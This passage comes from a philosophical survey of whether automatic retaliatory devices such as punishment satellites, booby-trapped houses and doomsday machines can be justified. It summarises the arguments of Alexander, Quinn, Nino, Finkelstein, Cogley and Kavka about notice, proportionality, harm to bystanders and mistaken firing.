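2. The satellite resembles these precautions in every way that matters, since it endangers only people who knowingly do wrong after a warning.
3. The satellite's penalty is therefore not excessive, even though it is far worse than the offender deserves.

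Alexander concluded that preventing wrongdoing and giving people what they deserve follow different rules. A preventive penalty need not be proportionate to the offence, but the act must be wrongful and the offender must have had notice. The offender has then taken a fair gamble, though a very bad one. Alexander thought this holds even if the satellite catches only one offender in three or waits a year before striking.

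Alexander accepted that if five hundred sunbathers are trespassing on a courthouse lawn, the sheriff may put an automatic machine gun on the roof, warn them that it will start firing in five minutes, and leave. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, objected that without further limits this reasoning could justify almost any act, as long as someone had threatened it to deter wrongdoing. Alan Goldman had already argued that a warning does not make an unjust act just. His example was a man who warns people that he will assault them if they say anything he believes to be false. Alexander replied that such speech is not wrongful, so his rules do not allow the assault. That answers Goldman's example but not the objection to shooting the sunbathers, because they are trespassing.

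Carlos Nino attacked the second premise in *Does Consent Override Proportionality?* (1986). He treated the last voluntary act before a harm as its cause, so the burglar causes his own death, as does the satellite's victim. A thief who goes to prison does not cause his own imprisonment, because judges and warders act after he does. But Nino thought the satellite differed from the householder's precautions because it was a public measure, and a state has no reason to create a device that leaves society with more harm than it would otherwise suffer. A government's retaliatory device would have to pass the same test, so warning the attacker would not be enough to justify it.

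### Quinn's automatic retaliators

The philosopher Warren Quinn used similar devices in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985) to argue that the right to punish comes from the right to protect oneself. In outline:

1. People may protect themselves by sincerely threatening to harm anyone who attacks them.
2. They may therefore set up a device that identifies attackers and carries out the threat automatically.
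3. Using the device is morally equivalent to having people carry out the threat.
4. People may therefore carry it out themselves, which is what punishment is.

Quinn's *Reply to Brook* (1994) states the principle behind this argument, which is that if someone has no good moral objection to a sincere threat, then other things being equal he has none to its being carried out. It follows that, other things being equal, someone who has a good objection to a threat being carried out also has a good objection to its being made. Quinn used "good objection" to mean a moral right to be free from what one objects to.

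Finkelstein thought Alexander and Quinn had both assumed away the hardest part of the problem. With an automatic device, a single decision covers both the threat and the harm, and the hope of preventing the crime can justify that decision. Without the device, a person has to decide again after the crime, when it is too late to prevent it. This is an objection to step 3, where Quinn moves from devices to people, and it suggests that automatic retaliation is easier to justify than retaliation by a person.

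Alexander imagined a castle owner who comes home to find crocodiles attacking a trespasser who had been warned about them. The owner could call them off with a whistle. If he has a duty to do so, Alexander wrote, people have a great incentive to build machines that nobody can call off. An abort code on a retaliatory device is like the whistle. If firing after an attack would be wrong, a good owner would have to use the code.

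### A device that harms only the attacker

A device whose payload kills only the people who ordered and carried out a first strike satisfies Alexander's rules if its owner has announced it and only a first strike triggers it. Perimeter would have failed his notice rule because the Soviet Union kept it secret. A device that enforced a demand for territory would fail his other rule, because refusing to hand over one's territory is not wrongful.

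Theories based on self-defence are stricter. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, starts from the principle that if someone's wrongdoing makes it inevitable that either they or someone else will be harmed, it is fair to let the harm fall on the wrongdoer, unless it is disproportionate. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, also argues that the grounds for self-defence can justify some deterrent violence.

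Retaliation comes too late to prevent the attack it answers, so this principle supports it only if it prevents further harm, for example by stopping the attacker from striking again or discouraging others from attacking. If the first strike has destroyed everything the victim could lose, and nobody else is in danger, firing prevents nothing. Cogley describes another version, from the philosopher Phillip Montague, that applies to the whole system at the time the state sets it up. On that version, the attacks the device was likely to prevent could justify it, even if a particular firing would do no good.

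Another problem is that some attackers sincerely believe they are in the right. Alexander mentioned soldiers on the wrong side of a war, who may not deserve punishment. He was not sure that a warning was enough to justify harming them, and suggested that defenders might have to bear some of the harm caused by the attackers' error. A government that launched missiles because of a false alarm would be in a similar position. Its strike would be unjustified, but its leaders might not be to blame if they sincerely believed they were under attack.

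### A device that also kills bystanders

Kavka thought nuclear retaliation would be wrong largely because it would kill millions of innocent civilians, in the attacking country and elsewhere. A device aimed only at the attacker therefore raises much of the same difficulty as one that would kill everyone.

The leader who orders an attack takes Alexander's gamble, but the leader's citizens do not, because most of them can do nothing to prevent the attack, though they may have heard the warning. Nino's theory does not justify killing them either, because it forbids using people for others' benefit without their consent. Quinn's principle, applied in reverse, suggests that people with a right not to be killed in retaliation have a good objection to the device that threatens to kill them.

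The attacker's guilt does not cancel the owner's, though an owner might argue that the attacker caused these deaths because the attack was the last voluntary act before them. Suppose a householder wires his house so that any burglary will blow up the whole street, and puts up a sign saying so. If a burglar breaks in, the surviving neighbours will blame the burglar, but they will also blame the householder, who knew what the bomb would do and could have bought a better lock.

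The owner might also say that the deaths were foreseen but not intended. According to Cogley, Quinn himself described the harm done by automatic retaliators this way. McMahan points out that there is no generally accepted test for telling the two apart. One test asks whether the owner's aims would have been achieved just as well if nobody had been there to die. A retaliatory device may pass this test, because once deterrence has failed, the deaths achieve nothing for its owner. But a kidnapper who wires a hostage to a bomb that explodes if the police enter may pass it too. He does not want the hostage to die, and the death would not help him, yet he is plainly responsible for it. Even unintended deaths have to be proportionate to the good the act is meant to achieve.

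A better defence is that the device saves more innocent people than it endangers. The philosopher David Boonin used a similar case against self-defence theories of punishment. He imagined a state that could deter more crime by also punishing offenders' children, saving five innocent people for each child harmed. Cogley replies that his own principle allows harm to be shifted only onto those whose wrongdoing made it inevitable. Reducing the total harm to innocent people needs a different justification.

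Boonin's children are deliberate targets, and a device might make even the bystanders safer. If an ordinary nuclear war would probably kill them through fallout or famine, they could reasonably accept a small risk from a device that made such a war much less likely. That is a good argument for those bystanders, but not for people in a remote neutral country who would have survived an ordinary war. They have little to gain from someone else's doomsday machine, and nobody has asked whether they accept the risk.

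### A device that fires by mistake

When a device fires without an attack, both of Alexander's conditions fail, because its victims have done nothing wrong and could not have avoided the harm by heeding a warning. His satellite never makes mistakes, but he recognised that real systems do, and thought this mattered to whether to punish at all and how severe the harshest penalty should be. For a retaliatory device, the possibility of mistakes is a reason to choose a smaller payload or not to build it.

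Nino's test for causation now counts against the owner, because nobody attacked and the last voluntary act before the deaths may well be the owner's decision to arm the device. A faulty sensor would be a weak excuse if the owner knew that sensors sometimes fail.

A defender of building the device could point out that societies accept some risk to innocent people. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, but most of us would not abolish courts. Kavka describes a driver who speeds to get a sick person to hospital, knowing that this could cause a fatal accident. He distinguishes this from joining a violent gang, which brings a risk of later killing someone on purpose. The owner of a device that might misfire is more like the driver, because they do not want a false firing and can take precautions against it.

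The comparison fails because of the size of the risk. If the yearly chance of a false firing is 1 in 10,000, a payload that would kill 100 million people causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, and one that would kill everyone causes about 800,000. Deaths from a false firing also cannot be remedied, whereas a court can release a prisoner when it discovers its mistake. Alexander suggested that drivers with a good reason to speed might receive compensation for damage from speed bumps, and a device's owner could likewise compensate the victims of a false firing that destroyed only property.
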